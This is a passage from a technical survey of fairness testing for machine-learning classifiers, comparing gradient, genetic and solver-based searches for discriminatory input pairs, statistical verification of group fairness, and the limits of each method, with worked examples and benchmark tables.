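Suppose the global phase finds the pair at $n=5$ in the small network. Adding 1 leads to the other discriminatory pair, at $n=6$, which AEQUITAS records as a second case. Another step in the same direction gives $n=7$, where both applicants are accepted, so the walk has left the discriminatory region.

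AEQUITAS has three strategies for the local phase. The *random* strategy always picks the attribute and the direction of change uniformly at random. The *semi-directed* strategy learns which direction is more likely to reveal discrimination for each attribute. If subtracting 1 leads to a discriminatory case, or adding 1 leads to a harmless one, the chance of subtracting from that attribute rises by 0.001, and in the opposite cases it falls by the same amount. The *fully directed* strategy also learns which attributes to change, by raising an attribute's chance whenever changing it leads to a discriminatory case. If the adjustments are too large, the search may favour certain changes too early and never visit some discriminatory regions, but if they are too small, it hardly differs from the random strategy.

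Udeshi and colleagues tested six classifiers on census data with sex as the protected attribute. For four of them, these are the shares of generated inputs that were discriminatory:

| Classifier | Random sampling | AEQUITAS random | Semi-directed | Fully directed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine designed to be fair | 3.45% | 39.4% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| Random forest | 8.34% | 18.3% | 21.7% | 35.0% |
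| Neural network | 0.35% | 2.15% | 2.39% | 2.90% |
| Standard support vector machine | 0.18% | 0.53% | 0.57% | 1.22% |

These figures are dated, but they show how much the local phase contributes. On the neural network, the fully directed strategy took 208 seconds to generate 10,000 discriminatory inputs, while random sampling took 6,157. The figures in the last column reflect where AEQUITAS searched, not how common discrimination is. For the "fair" classifier, the column gives 70%, but random sampling puts the true share at about 4%.

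### Following the gradient

Random local steps don't use the network's gradients. *Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes ADF, which uses gradients to move towards the *decision boundary*, where the model switches from one answer to the other. If a person and their counterpart with other protected values are both close to the boundary, a small change is more likely to leave them on opposite sides.

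The global phase starts with a person from the data set and repeats these steps:

1. Test the person with other protected values, and stop if the decision changes.
2. Choose the counterpart $x'$ whose score differs most from that of the person $x$.
3. Compute the gradients $g$ and $g'$ of the loss for $x$ and $x'$. The *loss* measures how badly the model's output fits a given label, so raising it pushes the score away from that label.
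4. Move every unprotected attribute for which the two gradients have the same sign.

With step size $s$, the update rule is

$$d_a=\begin{cases}\mathrm{sign}(g_a)&\text{if } a \text{ is unprotected and } \mathrm{sign}(g_a)=\mathrm{sign}(g'_a),\\0&\text{otherwise,}\end{cases}\qquad x\leftarrow\mathrm{clip}(x+s\,d).$$

The clip function moves any value outside its valid range back to the nearest limit. The counterpart gets the same changes, so the two people still differ only in protected attributes.

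As printed, the loss uses the person's true label. If the model is already wrong about someone, raising this loss pushes the score further from the boundary. Using the model's own decision as the label avoids the problem, and the small network then gives the following results with steps of 1:

| Starting $n$ | Gradient for $p=0$ | Gradient for $p=1$ | What the search does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | zero | zero | stays where it is |
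| 4 | zero | positive | stays, because the signs differ |
| 5–6 | – | – | has already found a pair |
| 7–8 | negative | negative | moves down to the pair at $n=6$ |
| 9–10 | zero | zero | stays where it is |

A search starting from $n=7$ needs only one step to find a discriminatory pair. But the search fails from seven of the eleven starting values, including $n=4$, which is right next to a pair.

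Another weakness is that a small step in the encoded values can be a large change to the person they describe. In Zhang and colleagues' census example, the person works 40 hours a week and has country code 100, which stands for a missing value. One step raises the hours to 41 and lowers the country code to 99, but valid country codes only go up to 39, so the clip function changes it to 39, turning an unknown country into a specific one. The same step changes three other category codes by 1, although neighbouring codes needn't have anything in common. The resulting pair is still discriminatory.

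Once ADF has found a pair, its local phase looks for more nearby. It now wants to leave both scores almost unchanged, so it favours attributes with small gradients. The probability of choosing unprotected attribute $a$ is

$$P(a)=\frac{1/(|g_a|+|g'_a|)}{\sum_b 1/(|g_b|+|g'_b|)},$$

where the sum covers all unprotected attributes. ADF then adds or subtracts 1 with equal chance. The small network has only one unprotected attribute, so ADF must choose it. From $n=5$, adding 1 leads to the other pair, at $n=6$. Subtracting 1 leads to $n=4$, where the scores are −1 and 0 and the network rejects both applicants.

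In the census example, weekly hours have a probability of 0.612. ADF changes them from 41 back to 40 and counts the result as a new discriminatory case.

*Efficient White-Box Fairness Testing through Gradient Search*, by Zhang, Zhang and Zhang, introduces EIDIG, which keeps the two phases but reuses information from earlier steps to converge faster or compute gradients less often. The abstract reports 19% more discriminatory cases than the best earlier method and a speedup of 121%. *MAFT* (2024) makes the approach usable on black-box models by estimating gradients from the model's outputs. The simplest way to do this is to change each attribute slightly in turn and measure how much the score changes, which takes at least 13 extra runs for a person with 13 attributes.

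### Biased neurons and genetic algorithms

Zheng and colleagues suspected that looking only at the final score wastes information about where in the network the discrimination arises. Their tool, NeuronFair, starts by running the network on many pairs of people who differ only in the protected attribute. For each neuron, it averages the absolute difference between the two outputs:

$$z=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}|h(x_i)-h(x_i')|.$$

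It picks the layer that reacts most strongly overall and calls the neurons above a threshold in that layer *biased*. The search then follows the gradient of an objective built from these neurons instead of the gradient of the final loss. To vary the results, it regularly adds a random 5% of the layer's neurons to the objective. It also carries over part of the previous gradient:

$$G_{t+1}=\mu G_t+\nabla J(x_t),$$

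with $\mu=0.1$ in the global phase. This is called *momentum*, and it keeps the search moving in a direction that has been consistent over several steps. NeuronFair adds the values of $G$ for the two people and moves each unprotected attribute according to the sign of the sum.

In the small network, $h_2$ doesn't depend on $p$, so $h_1$ is the only biased neuron. For $n=9$ and $n=10$, the final score is flat because $h_1$ and $h_2$ rise together and cancel out. But $h_1$ itself still changes with $n$, and the printed objective pushes $n$ down until the search reaches the pair at $n=6$. For $n$ from 0 to 3, $h_1$ is inactive in both copies, so NeuronFair has no gradient to follow either.

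*Explanation-Guided Fairness Testing through Genetic Algorithm* (2022) describes ExpGA, which needs no gradients and therefore also works on black-box models. ExpGA first uses explanations of individual decisions to find people for whom the protected attribute seems to matter. It then uses a genetic algorithm to produce variants of these seeds. Genetic algorithms generally combine attribute values from two candidates, change some values at random, keep the candidates that score best on a chosen fitness measure, and repeat.

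How well the search finds discriminatory pairs depends on the fitness measure. Suppose the measure is the difference between the two people's scores. For the small network, this difference is 0 for $n$ up to 3, 1 at $n=4$, and 2 for every $n$ from 5 to 10. The search would quickly leave the low values, but it would have no guidance from $n=10$ to the discriminatory pairs at $n=5$ and $n=6$, because the measure is the same from 5 to 10. A measure that also includes the distance to the threshold would help.

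### What the large counts mean

Zheng and colleagues compared four of these tools and counted distinct discriminatory cases. The results, which are also history by now, include:

| Data and protected attribute | AEQUITAS | ADF | EIDIG | NeuronFair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 1,995 | 33,365 | 57,386 | 122,370 |
| Adult, race | 13,132 | 57,716 | 88,650 | 172,995 |
| Adult, age | 24,495 | 188,057 | 251,156 | 358,201 |
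| Bank Marketing, age | 10,138 | 167,361 | 197,341 | 302,821 |
| COMPAS, race | 658 | 12,335 | 13,451 | 11,232 |

SG, which calls a solver for each new person, was compared with NeuronFair separately, under a limit of 500 seconds. On the Adult data, with sex as the protected attribute, SG found 195 cases and NeuronFair found 4,048.

Nearly all the cases in the table come from the local phase. NeuronFair's global phase used 1,000 seeds and stopped at the first case for each, so it found at most 1,000 of the 122,370 cases in the first row. The other 99% are neighbours of those cases. The tool removes exact duplicates, but two people who differ only by an hour of work a week still count as two cases. ADF's local phase favours such changes, because it is more likely to change attributes that hardly affect the decision.

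A second experiment suggests that the extra cases add little. Zheng and colleagues retrained each network on a random 10% of the cases that each tool had found. For the Adult data with sex protected, that was about 200 cases from AEQUITAS and about 12,000 from NeuronFair. Before retraining, 2.88% of randomly sampled people were discriminatory cases. Retraining lowered the rate to 0.45% with AEQUITAS's cases and 0.19% with NeuronFair's, so AEQUITAS's 200 cases were enough to remove most of the discrimination that random sampling could detect.

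At the 2.88% rate, about 35 random draws are enough to expect one discriminatory case in the original network, so random sampling can show that such a network discriminates without using gradients. The advanced searches are useful for collecting many cases for retraining, or for networks where discrimination is much rarer.

NeuronFair does worse than ADF and EIDIG only in the COMPAS row. In this version of the data, one-hot encoding turns each record into 400 inputs, most of them 0. Zheng and colleagues suspect that such sparse inputs make the gradients from biased neurons less useful. The search may also produce invalid records, because the printed algorithm clips each input separately, so a step can switch on two categories of the same attribute.

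### Where search fails

*Flat regions* stop a gradient search completely. An inactive neuron passes no gradient back, and in a deep network a whole layer can be inactive for some people. Very confident decisions can also produce a zero gradient. For a score of 17, for example, single-precision arithmetic can round the sigmoid to exactly 1, which makes the gradient of the loss 0. Because ADF uses the signs of gradients, it can handle small gradients but not zero ones. Zheng and colleagues also found that small gradients lead to very similar cases. NeuronFair reduces both problems by starting from a layer closer to the input, so the gradient passes through fewer layers.

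Seeds determine which parts of the domain a search can reach. ADF starts from real records, and German Credit has only 1,000. If all of them lie in flat regions or far from any discriminatory pair, the global phase finds nothing and the local phase never begins. According to *Enhanced Fairness Testing via Generating Effective Initial* (2022), most earlier work had improved the later phases and neglected the seeds. Seeds can also come from a solver, as in HyFair by Akash and colleagues.

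The search can also produce unrealistic people, because clipping checks each attribute separately and so can't catch impossible combinations. *Testing Individual Fairness in Graph Neural Networks* notes that gradient-based tools often fail to produce natural cases. *Latent Imitator* (2023) varies the inputs to a generative model instead of the attributes themselves. The model turns these inputs, which are short lists of numbers, into realistic records, and the search relies on it to keep the attributes consistent. This makes impossible people less likely, but it also limits the search to the kinds of people the model has learned to produce.

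*Very rare pairs* are the hardest case. The network in the earlier example of fractional inputs accepts $p=0$ when $n>6.5$ and $p=1$ when $n>6.1$. A search that always steps by 1 towards the boundary alternates between 7 and 6 until it runs out of time. If $n$ must be a whole number, the network is fair, but the search can't establish this. If fractional values are allowed, the search steps over the discriminatory pairs, which have $n$ between 6.1 and 6.5. Smaller steps would find them, but someone first has to suspect that they exist.

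Real networks can also have rare discriminatory pairs. For example, PyCT found pairs in BM1 to BM4 that random tests had missed. A local phase can help only after something else has found the first pair.

### Causal hints and tools from 2025 and 2026

Du and Chen (2025), in *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing*, leave the existing searches in place and change what they vary. Their framework, CausalFT, rests on the observation that a protected attribute often affects the decision together with one particular unprotected attribute. In the Adult data, for example, age and marital status interact strongly. The framework works in three stages:

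1. From the training data, estimate a graph of causes and effects. Choose the unprotected attribute that has the strongest direct link to the protected one and also influences the outcome.
2. Start each search from two people who may differ in both attributes. Keep these two attributes fixed while the search changes the others.
3. At the end, the two people may differ in the unprotected attribute as well, so they may not form a valid pair. Look for a real test record that differs from one of them only in the protected attribute, and count the new pair if the decisions differ.

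Du and Chen combined CausalFT with ADF, EIDIG, NeuronFair, SG, ExpGA and BREAM, another black-box search. They used eight data sets, four kinds of model and 10,000 generated people per run. CausalFT improved the results in 1,209 of 1,296 comparisons (93%) and added at most about 270 seconds. In 64% of comparisons, it beat a method that picks the second attribute by correlation, and it did about equally well in another 34%.

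Only a third of the 1,296 comparisons count discriminatory cases. The others measure differences between groups among the generated people, and a search can increase those without finding a single additional pair. The gains in actual cases are moderate. For one of the two neural networks on the Adult data, with sex protected, the share of discriminatory cases changed as follows:

| Search | Without CausalFT | With CausalFT |
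|---|---|---|
| ADF | 27.2% | 28.4% |
| EIDIG | 30.8% | 30.1% |
| NeuronFair | 32.5% | 36.1% |
| SG | 22.6% | 24.8% |
| ExpGA | 26.7% | 24.9% |
| BREAM | 25.0% | 26.6% |

Two of the six searches did worse. The paper gives the largest gain as 420 additional cases, but its tables imply larger ones, such as about 640 for SG on crime data with race protected.

The last stage should make the pairs more realistic, because one person in each pair must come from the test data. But the reported counts don't fit this rule. German Credit has 300 test records, so with two values for sex, at most 600 different people could belong to a valid pair. The paper reports a share of about a third of 10,000 for NeuronFair with CausalFT, which would be more than 3,000. The code may apply the rule more loosely than the text describes. If so, many of the pairs contain no real record.

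*FairLint-DL* (2026) runs gradient search in a programmer's editor. The user right-clicks on a data file, and the tool trains its own small network on the data and searches that network for discrimination. This network may differ from the one the programmer deploys, like the stand-ins in the section on black-box models. The search builds on *Information-Theoretic Testing and Debugging of Fairness Defects in Deep Neural Networks* (2023), which looks for people whose protected variants split into as many groups with different outputs as possible. *FairLint-DL* first follows the gradient to raise a discrimination score, then adds random noise to the unprotected attributes and keeps the neighbours that score above 0.1 bits. A full analysis takes about 12 seconds when a trained network is already stored.

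The tool scored 500 people from the Adult data and found 96.0% of them above the threshold. For Bank Marketing the share was 51.6%, and for German Credit it was 100%. The paper concludes that the Adult network changes its prediction for nearly everyone when protected attributes change. The printed formula doesn't support this. It averages the predicted probability over all protected values, calls the result $\bar P$, and computes the entropy

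$$-\sum_y\bar P(y)\log_2\bar P(y).$$

The entropy score mixes discrimination with ordinary uncertainty. If a network ignores race and sex and gives someone a 50% chance of a yes whatever their values, the entropy is 1 bit, the highest possible score. Anyone whose average probability is between about 1.3% and 98.7% scores above the threshold. Subtracting the average entropy of the separate predictions would remove the ordinary uncertainty from the score.

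On German Credit, everyone scored above the threshold, but the lowest probability across a person's protected variants was on average 94% of the highest. So the protected attributes had little effect on most people's probabilities. The network's accuracy was only 68.5%, so the high scores probably reflect its uncertainty.

A search also leaves the auditor with a long list of cases and no explanation of what they have in common. *Fairness Invariants* (Akash, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a tool called Remi, which labels each pair of people as treated equally or unequally and trains a decision tree on the labels. The branches that lead to unequal treatment become rules, such as an age of at most 20.5 combined with few prior offences. While the model is in use, the rules can trigger human review or change the decision.

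Remi also builds pairs differently. If changing someone's sex from male to female would leave a woman recorded as a husband, Remi changes the relationship to "wife" as well, whereas HyFair's rule of thumb excluded such comparisons. The adjusted pairs do not fit the basic definition, because an unprotected attribute differs too.

This change has a large effect in the paper's hiring example. The program reads only college rank and years of experience, so under the basic definition it can't discriminate by ethnicity. But ethnicity affects college rank in the example's population model, so Remi adjusts the rank along with the ethnicity. With that adjustment, 2,250 of 30,000 sampled applicants get a different decision from their counterpart. Remi's 97 rules cover 98% of these cases, and using them as safeguards leaves only two. The results are weaker on neural networks, where discriminatory decisions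 fall by 40% to 70%.

### Text classifiers and language models

Text is harder to search than a table because most random changes to a sentence produce nonsense. Zhang and colleagues extended ADF to text classifiers in 2021. One of their tasks was to decide whether a comment on Wikipedia's discussion pages is toxic. They listed the words that express each protected attribute, such as 160 names of countries, and the search then works as follows:

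1. Replace the protected word in a comment with each alternative, and check whether the classification changes.
2. If it doesn't, choose the version whose score differs most from the original.
3. Use the two gradients to find the unprotected word with the most influence.
4. Replace that word with one of its ten closest synonyms in both versions, and test again.

This method found 2.68 times as many discriminatory cases as random word changes in the same time. But the paper's example shows how hard it is to define the unprotected part of a text. With ethnicity as the protected attribute, the tool treats "African" as the protected word, but it also replaces "Jews" with "Gypsies" as if these were neutral synonyms. The final pair is still valid in form because both versions contain the same replacement, but the word list missed two words that clearly refer to ethnic groups.

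The same kind of test works on a language model that makes decisions. A tester writes an applicant's record into a prompt, asks for a yes or a no, and sends the prompt again with only the protected details changed. Each run again takes a fixed amount of computation, roughly a trillion operations for a model with a billion parameters and a prompt of 500 tokens (words or parts of words). Current hardware handles this routinely, while exact verification is still difficult for transformers with 76,000 parameters. Searches that need only the model's answers can vary the rest of the record, such as the applicant's experience or savings, to look for people near the boundary between a yes and a no.

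Stating the applicant's race isolates that protected attribute, but few real applications state it. Changing the name is more natural, but a name can suggest sex, ethnicity, age and social class at once, so if the model's answer changes, it is unclear which of these caused the change.

Language models also often choose their words partly at random, so they can give different answers to the same prompt. If a model says yes to an applicant with probability $q$, two independent answers to identical prompts differ with probability

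$$2q(1-q).$$

For $q=0.9$ this is 18%, so a search that counts every difference as discrimination would report 18 "discriminatory pairs" per 100 tests of a model that ignores the protected attribute. Zhang and colleagues' classifiers don't have this problem, because they always return the same output for the same text.

One remedy is to compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no" directly, if the provider reveals them. Otherwise the tester has to repeat each prompt and compare the rates of "yes". The tester needs about 200 answers to each version, or 400 runs instead of two, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 90% and 80% at the usual 5% significance level. Control pairs that differ only in an irrelevant detail, such as the applicant's street number, also help, because a model's answers may shift after any change in wording.

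If the model writes a recommendation instead of a yes or no, someone also has to decide what counts as a different outcome. A person or a second model can judge the texts, but a judge who sees the applicant's name may be biased too. Removing the protected details before judging reduces this risk.

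## What each method shows when it finds nothing

A single discriminatory pair proves that a model discriminates. If a method finds no pair, the strength of the evidence depends on the method. Random sampling gives a statistical upper bound on how common discriminatory pairs are. An UNSAT result proves that none exist in the domain the solver was given, while a timeout provides neither a bound nor a proof.

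### Random sampling

Let $q$ be the share of valid inputs that belong to a discriminatory pair. Suppose a tester draws $m$ inputs independently, each with the same chance, and runs the model on each with every possible protected value. Each draw misses with probability $1-q$, so all of them miss with probability

$$(1-q)^m.$$

In the small network from the section on constraints, $q$ is 2/11, and ten draws all miss about 13% of the time. To turn $m$ misses into an upper bound on $q$, set this probability to 5% and solve:

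$$q=1-0.05^{1/m}\approx\frac{3}{m}.$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. A model with a larger $q$ would pass such a test less than 5% of the time, so this is a 95% upper bound. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that no patient in a trial had. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that observing no events doesn't show that a treatment is free of the effect.

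The credit network GC3 has a domain of 435 trillion people. If a million random draws all missed, the upper bound on the share of people in discriminatory pairs would be three in a million, or 1.3 billion people. Lowering the bound to a single person would take 1.3 quadrillion draws, three times the number of people in the domain, so testing everyone once would be quicker and would leave no doubt.

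The tester can check the results at any time and stop early without weakening the bound. The bound is wrong only if roughly the first $3/q$ draws all miss, which has a 5% chance no matter when the tester stops. Retraining the model after each failure and testing again makes a lucky pass more likely, because each new model gets another chance. If a lender tested 14 models, each with $q$ exactly at the bound, there would be about an even chance that at least one passed.

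### Guided search

The formula requires independent draws from a fixed distribution, but a guided search uses earlier results to choose each person. On the small network, ADF's gradient search never moves if it starts at $n=0$, so after a thousand steps it has tested the same person a thousand times. Putting $m=1{,}000$ into the formula would give a bound of 0.3%, but the true share is 18%. A tester can still apply the formula to the part of a search that samples at random, such as the global phase of AEQUITAS.

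Software testers have the same problem with *fuzzing*, which runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, asks what assurance a fuzzing campaign gives if it exposes no bugs. One answer, from *STADS* (2018), is to estimate the probability that the next input will make the program do something new, such as take a new path through its code. This estimate serves as an upper bound on the chance that the next input reveals a new vulnerability.

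That estimate doesn't apply directly to discrimination, because a discriminatory pair need not lie on a new path. In the small network, $n=6$ and $n=7$ have the same activation pattern, but only $n=6$ gives a discriminatory pair. Existing estimates also significantly understate the remaining risk when a fuzzer uses feedback from earlier inputs, according to a finding cited in *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025).

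### Statistical verification

Some tools check group fairness rather than search for discriminatory pairs. They estimate how often a model approves each group and give a guarantee with the estimate. *Quantifying Program Bias* (Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2017) uses FairSquare to compute guaranteed bounds on the ratio of two approval rates. *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (Bastani, Zhang and Solar-Lezama, 2018) uses a tool called VeriFair to estimate the rates by sampling. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks Against Group Fairness* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2021) also uses sampling, but builds a *Markov chain* from the results, which is a set of states with a probability for each move between them.

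| Method | What it guarantees | Stated chance of error | Population |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairSquare | the ratio of approval rates is above or below a limit | none | people generated by a population model |
| VeriFair | the verdict on a chosen group-fairness rule is right | one in ten billion in the main tests | people generated by a population model |
| Markov chain | the estimated difference in rates is within 0.01 of the truth | 10% | uniformly random inputs, unless the user supplies a distribution |

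FairSquare translates the population model and the decision program into constraints. The people who are, say, female and approved form a region of the input space. An SMT solver finds boxes inside this region, and the tool adds up their probabilities to get a lower bound on the region's probability. Doing the same for everyone outside the region gives an upper bound. The tool stops when the bounds put the ratio on one side of the limit.

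Albarghouthi and colleagues tested FairSquare on 39 combinations of program and population model, with a limit of 0.85 on the ratio. It proved 21 fair and 11 unfair. The verdict can change with the population model. One small decision tree was fair when all attributes were independent, but unfair under both models that included correlations. The largest neural networks tested had only two hidden neurons.

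VeriFair only has to run the model, so it can handle much larger ones. It draws people from each group, updates the two approval rates, and stops when the remaining error can no longer change the verdict. Here, checking the results repeatedly does matter, because a rate can drift across the limit by chance. Bastani and colleagues therefore use an error margin that holds at whatever point the tool stops. After $n$ draws from a group, it is

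$$\sqrt{\frac{\tfrac35\ln(\log_{1.1}n+1)+\tfrac59\ln(24/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $\delta$ is the allowed chance of error for that rate. With a total of one in ten billion split between two groups, 10,000 draws per group give a margin of about 4.2 percentage points. A million draws reduce it to 0.4.

VeriFair's largest test used a network that recognises sketches of dogs. This classifier and the network that generated the sketches had about 16 million parameters in total. VeriFair checked whether the classifier recognised dogs drawn outside the United States at least 85% as often as dogs drawn inside it, which took 28,000 samples and about ten minutes. The true ratio was about 59%. When the researchers set the limit at 60%, the tool took 84 hours, and at 59% it had not produced a result after 96 hours.

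This weakness prevents sampling from proving individual fairness, which requires $q$ to be exactly 0. If the model is fair, the true value lies exactly on that limit, and any number of samples can only show that $q$ is below some positive number. VeriFair's general formula is also inefficient for rare events. To show at its usual confidence that $q$ is below one in a million, it would need about 18 trillion draws, even if all of them missed, while the simpler formula for misses needs 23 million.

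To build the Markov chain, Sun and colleagues record each input's protected group and the network's decision, then estimate the probability of each decision for each group. They can add states for individual neurons to see which contribute most to a difference between groups. Seven of the eight combinations of model and protected attribute met their limit of a 10-percentage-point difference between groups. In the eighth, a German Credit network, the rates for different age groups differed by up to 16.8 points.

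The stated accuracy of these results is doubtful. For the census network with sex as the protected attribute, the paper's formula requires more than 50,000 inputs per group, but the reported total is 2,850. With that total, an ordinary calculation gives a 90% margin of error of about 2.1 points for the difference, instead of the stated 1 point. The verdict still holds, because the measured difference was 3.1 points and the limit was 10.

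The choice of population and grouping matters more. Sun and colleagues drew the census inputs uniformly, and the network gave the positive answer to 85% of women and 88% of men. If that answer means an income above $50,000, as in the paper's example, these rates are far above the share of people in the data who earn that much, which is about a quarter. The credit network that failed on age later passed a test in which the researchers merged the ages into two groups and limited the ratio instead of the difference.

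### What UNSAT covers

A sound UNSAT answer has no sampling error, but it covers only the model, protected attributes and input ranges in the query. If the query includes only the ordinary country codes in the census data, for example, the answer doesn't cover applicants whose country is missing. It also doesn't cover a retrained model or decisions that a loan officer overrides.

Rounding can separate the certified model from the program that makes the decisions. Suppose a model approves anyone whose score is above 0, and the score is

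$$0.1p+0.2p+0.3(1-p)-0.3.$$

In exact arithmetic, this score is 0 for both $p=0$ and $p=1$, so a solver that uses these decimal weights certifies that the model rejects everyone. In standard double-precision arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 is slightly more than 0.3. The program therefore gives the applicant with $p=1$ a score of about $5.6\times10^{-17}$ and approves them, but rejects the applicant with $p=0$.

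Such cases are rare because the score must be extremely close to the threshold of 0. An auditor can guard against them by letting any score within a small margin of 0 count as either decision. If the query is still UNSAT and the rounding errors are smaller than the margin, the certificate also holds for the program. But if any applicant scores within the margin, the query will be SAT even when the protected attribute has no effect.

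A timeout gives no guarantee. In GC5, for example, FairQuant found pairs after three other tools had failed. Half an hour of random testing at 100,000 people per second would at least give an upper bound on $q$. If all 180 million draws missed, $q$ would be below about 1.7 in 100 million.

Partial certificates and sampling also work well together. Suppose a tool certifies 99% of the domain before it runs out of time, and a million random draws from the remaining 1% find no one who belongs to a discriminatory pair. With 95% confidence, at most three in a million people in the uncertified part belong to such pairs, so the share for the whole domain is at most three in 100 million.

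### Pairs that describe impossible people

If the input ranges are too loose, an UNSAT answer still holds for real applicants, but a pair the solver finds may describe people who can't exist. Running the pair on the model doesn't reveal the problem, because a network computes a score for any numbers. Someone has to check the pair against the rules of the data, add any missing rule as a constraint and run the solver again.

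Huang and colleagues illustrate PyCT with an example in which the solver changes the protected attribute from 0 to 6. A 6 would make sense for an attribute with at least seven values, but if the attribute is sex, coded as 0 or 1, no person could have that value.

Huang and colleagues used PyCT to find pairs in the bank networks BM1 to BM4 that about 10,000 random tests per network had missed. If age has many values, this could be because the solver can search all of them. But age has only two values in the version of the data that Kim and colleagues took from Fairify. If Huang and colleagues used the same version, finding a pair in BM2 after only 13 people would be surprising, and the solver may have chosen an age outside the valid range.

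### A share of the domain is not a share of applicants

FairQuant certified 58.44% of GC3's domain. This figure weights all 435 trillion possible people equally, so it isn't the share of applicants the network treats fairly. The German Credit data contain only 1,000 real people, and anywhere from none to all of them could lie in the certified part.

In the small network, the decision is fair at nine of the eleven values of $n$, or 82% of the domain. If 60% of real applicants have $n=5$ or $n=6$, the network treats only 40% fairly, but if none do, it treats all of them fairly.

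Kim and colleagues state that their percentages assume a uniform population, and that the method extends easily to other distributions. The tool would add up the probabilities of the certified boxes instead of their sizes. If the attributes are independent, the probability of a box is simply the product of the probabilities of its attribute ranges. But age, income and work experience are related, so a realistic calculation needs a population model, and any errors in that model carry over to the result.

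An auditor can check past applicants directly by running the model on each record with every protected value. If the decision doesn't change for any of 3,000 randomly chosen applications, the auditor can be 95% confident that at most about 0.1% of applicants in that population belong to discriminatory pairs. When no population model is available, Bastani and colleagues suggest running VeriFair on real applicants as they arrive, but an unfair model could then be in use for some time before the tool detects it.

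### The proxy objection

A model that doesn't take race as an input passes all these checks for discriminatory pairs, even if it uses postcode as a stand-in for race. Better solvers can't remove this limit. Suppose 80% of one racial group and 20% of another live in the north of a city, and a lender approves everyone in the north and nobody else. The lender then approves 80% of the first group and 20% of the second. But changing an applicant's race while keeping the postcode never changes the decision, so the solver correctly returns UNSAT.

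Bastani and colleagues note that models often reconstruct race or gender from other attributes when developers withhold them. None of the decision trees in the FairSquare experiments uses sex as an input, yet several are unfair to women under the population models with correlations. Albarghouthi and colleagues also test a smaller example, a hiring program much like the one in Remi's example, with a population model in which ethnicity again affects college rank. FairSquare proves that the program hires minority applicants at less than 90% of the rate for others. When the researchers give experience five times its original weight, FairSquare proves that the ratio of the two hiring rates is above 90%.

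An auditor can try to catch proxies with ε-fairness, which lets unprotected attributes differ within set limits. If postcode can vary freely, the solver compares a northern applicant with a southern one and finds the lender's rule. But it would also report a violation by an insurer that uses postcode only to assess flood risk. The auditor also has to know which attributes are proxies, and several harmless-looking attributes may reveal race only in combination. If the auditor lets every attribute correlated with race vary freely, a model can pass only by ignoring nearly all its information.

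Causal definitions try to separate legitimate effects from illegitimate ones. *Path-specific causal fairness*, one of the rules that VeriFair can check, allows a protected attribute to affect the decision through chosen attributes called *mediators*. In hiring, a college degree might be one. The check redraws the mediator for each minority applicant as if that person belonged to the majority, and keeps the other attributes as they are. It then requires

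$$\mu_{\min}-\mu_{\mathrm{maj}}\ge -c,$$

where $\mu_{\min}$ is the minority's approval rate after this change, $\mu_{\mathrm{maj}}$ is the majority's rate, and $c$ is the allowed gap.

If the auditor does not accept postcode as a mediator, the lender in the example has a difference of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 and fails for any reasonable $c$. If the auditor does accept it, the check redraws the postcodes and 80% of the minority applicants get a northern one. The difference is then 0, and the lender passes. The definition makes this choice explicit, but someone still has to decide which effects are legitimate and supply a causal model.

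Bastani and colleagues applied this check to a decision tree, a support vector machine and a small neural network, with years of education as the mediator. All three passed, although the tree and the support vector machine had failed demographic parity under the same population model. Education may explain the difference, but the two rules also measure disparity differently. Approval rates of 5% and 10% fail demographic parity, which requires a ratio of at least 0.85, but pass the causal rule, which allows a gap of 15 percentage points. The causal rule also compares averages, so unfair decisions in opposite directions can cancel out.

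Remi, the tool by Akash and colleagues that adjusts college rank along with ethnicity, avoids this cancellation by comparing one person at a time. Its result depends on what each applicant's college rank would have been if their ethnicity were different, which nobody can observe.

Bias can also enter through the training data without producing any discriminatory pair. Kim, Mitchell and Wang (2026), in *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation*, look for cases where changing a few training labels and retraining the network changes a person's result. They can restrict the search to people whose result stays the same when their protected attribute changes, and who therefore pass the usual test. A changed result shows that the decision depends on those labels, but not that the labels were biased. There are about $2.7\times10^{33}$ ways to choose ten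 labels out of 10,000, so the method uses heuristics to pick promising ones. If it finds no such change, the decision may still depend on biased labels.

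## Solvers and search on the same networks

Most papers compare solvers with other solvers, or searches with other searches. The experiments below test both kinds of tool on the same neural networks, or at least on networks with the same name.

### SG against ADF and ExpGA

The earliest of these comparisons used SG, which fits a small decision tree around one person and uses a solver to find someone on a different path through it. *White-box fairness testing through adversarial sampling* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) introduced ADF, the gradient search, and reported that it took between a seventh and a half of the time earlier tools needed. In the extended version, Zhang and colleagues gave ADF and SG 500 seconds each on six-layer networks. The table gives the number of cases, meaning distinct people who belong to a discriminatory pair. The success rate is the share of distinct people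 tested who were cases, and the time per case comes from a separate run that stopped at 1,000 cases.

| Data and protected attribute | SG: cases | ADF: cases | SG: success rate | ADF: success rate | SG: seconds per case | ADF: seconds per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, age | 544 | 3,453 | 42.2% | 42.1% | 0.72 | 0.06 |
| Adult, race | 632 | 4,290 | 41.0% | 40.2% | 0.51 | 0.07 |
| Adult, sex | 280 | 4,164 | 18.9% | 18.1% | 2.13 | 0.08 |
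| Bank Marketing, age | 842 | 3,587 | 60.8% | 60.7% | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| German Credit, age | 1,574 | 3,923 | 57.2% | 68.0% | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| German Credit, sex | 926 | 4,091 | 28.9% | 27.8% | 0.48 | 0.10 |

ADF found 2.5 to 15 times as many cases as SG because it tested 12 to 46 people per second, compared with three to six for SG. ADF's success rate was slightly lower than SG's in five of the six rows, and its higher average (42.8% against 41.5%) comes entirely from German Credit with age protected.

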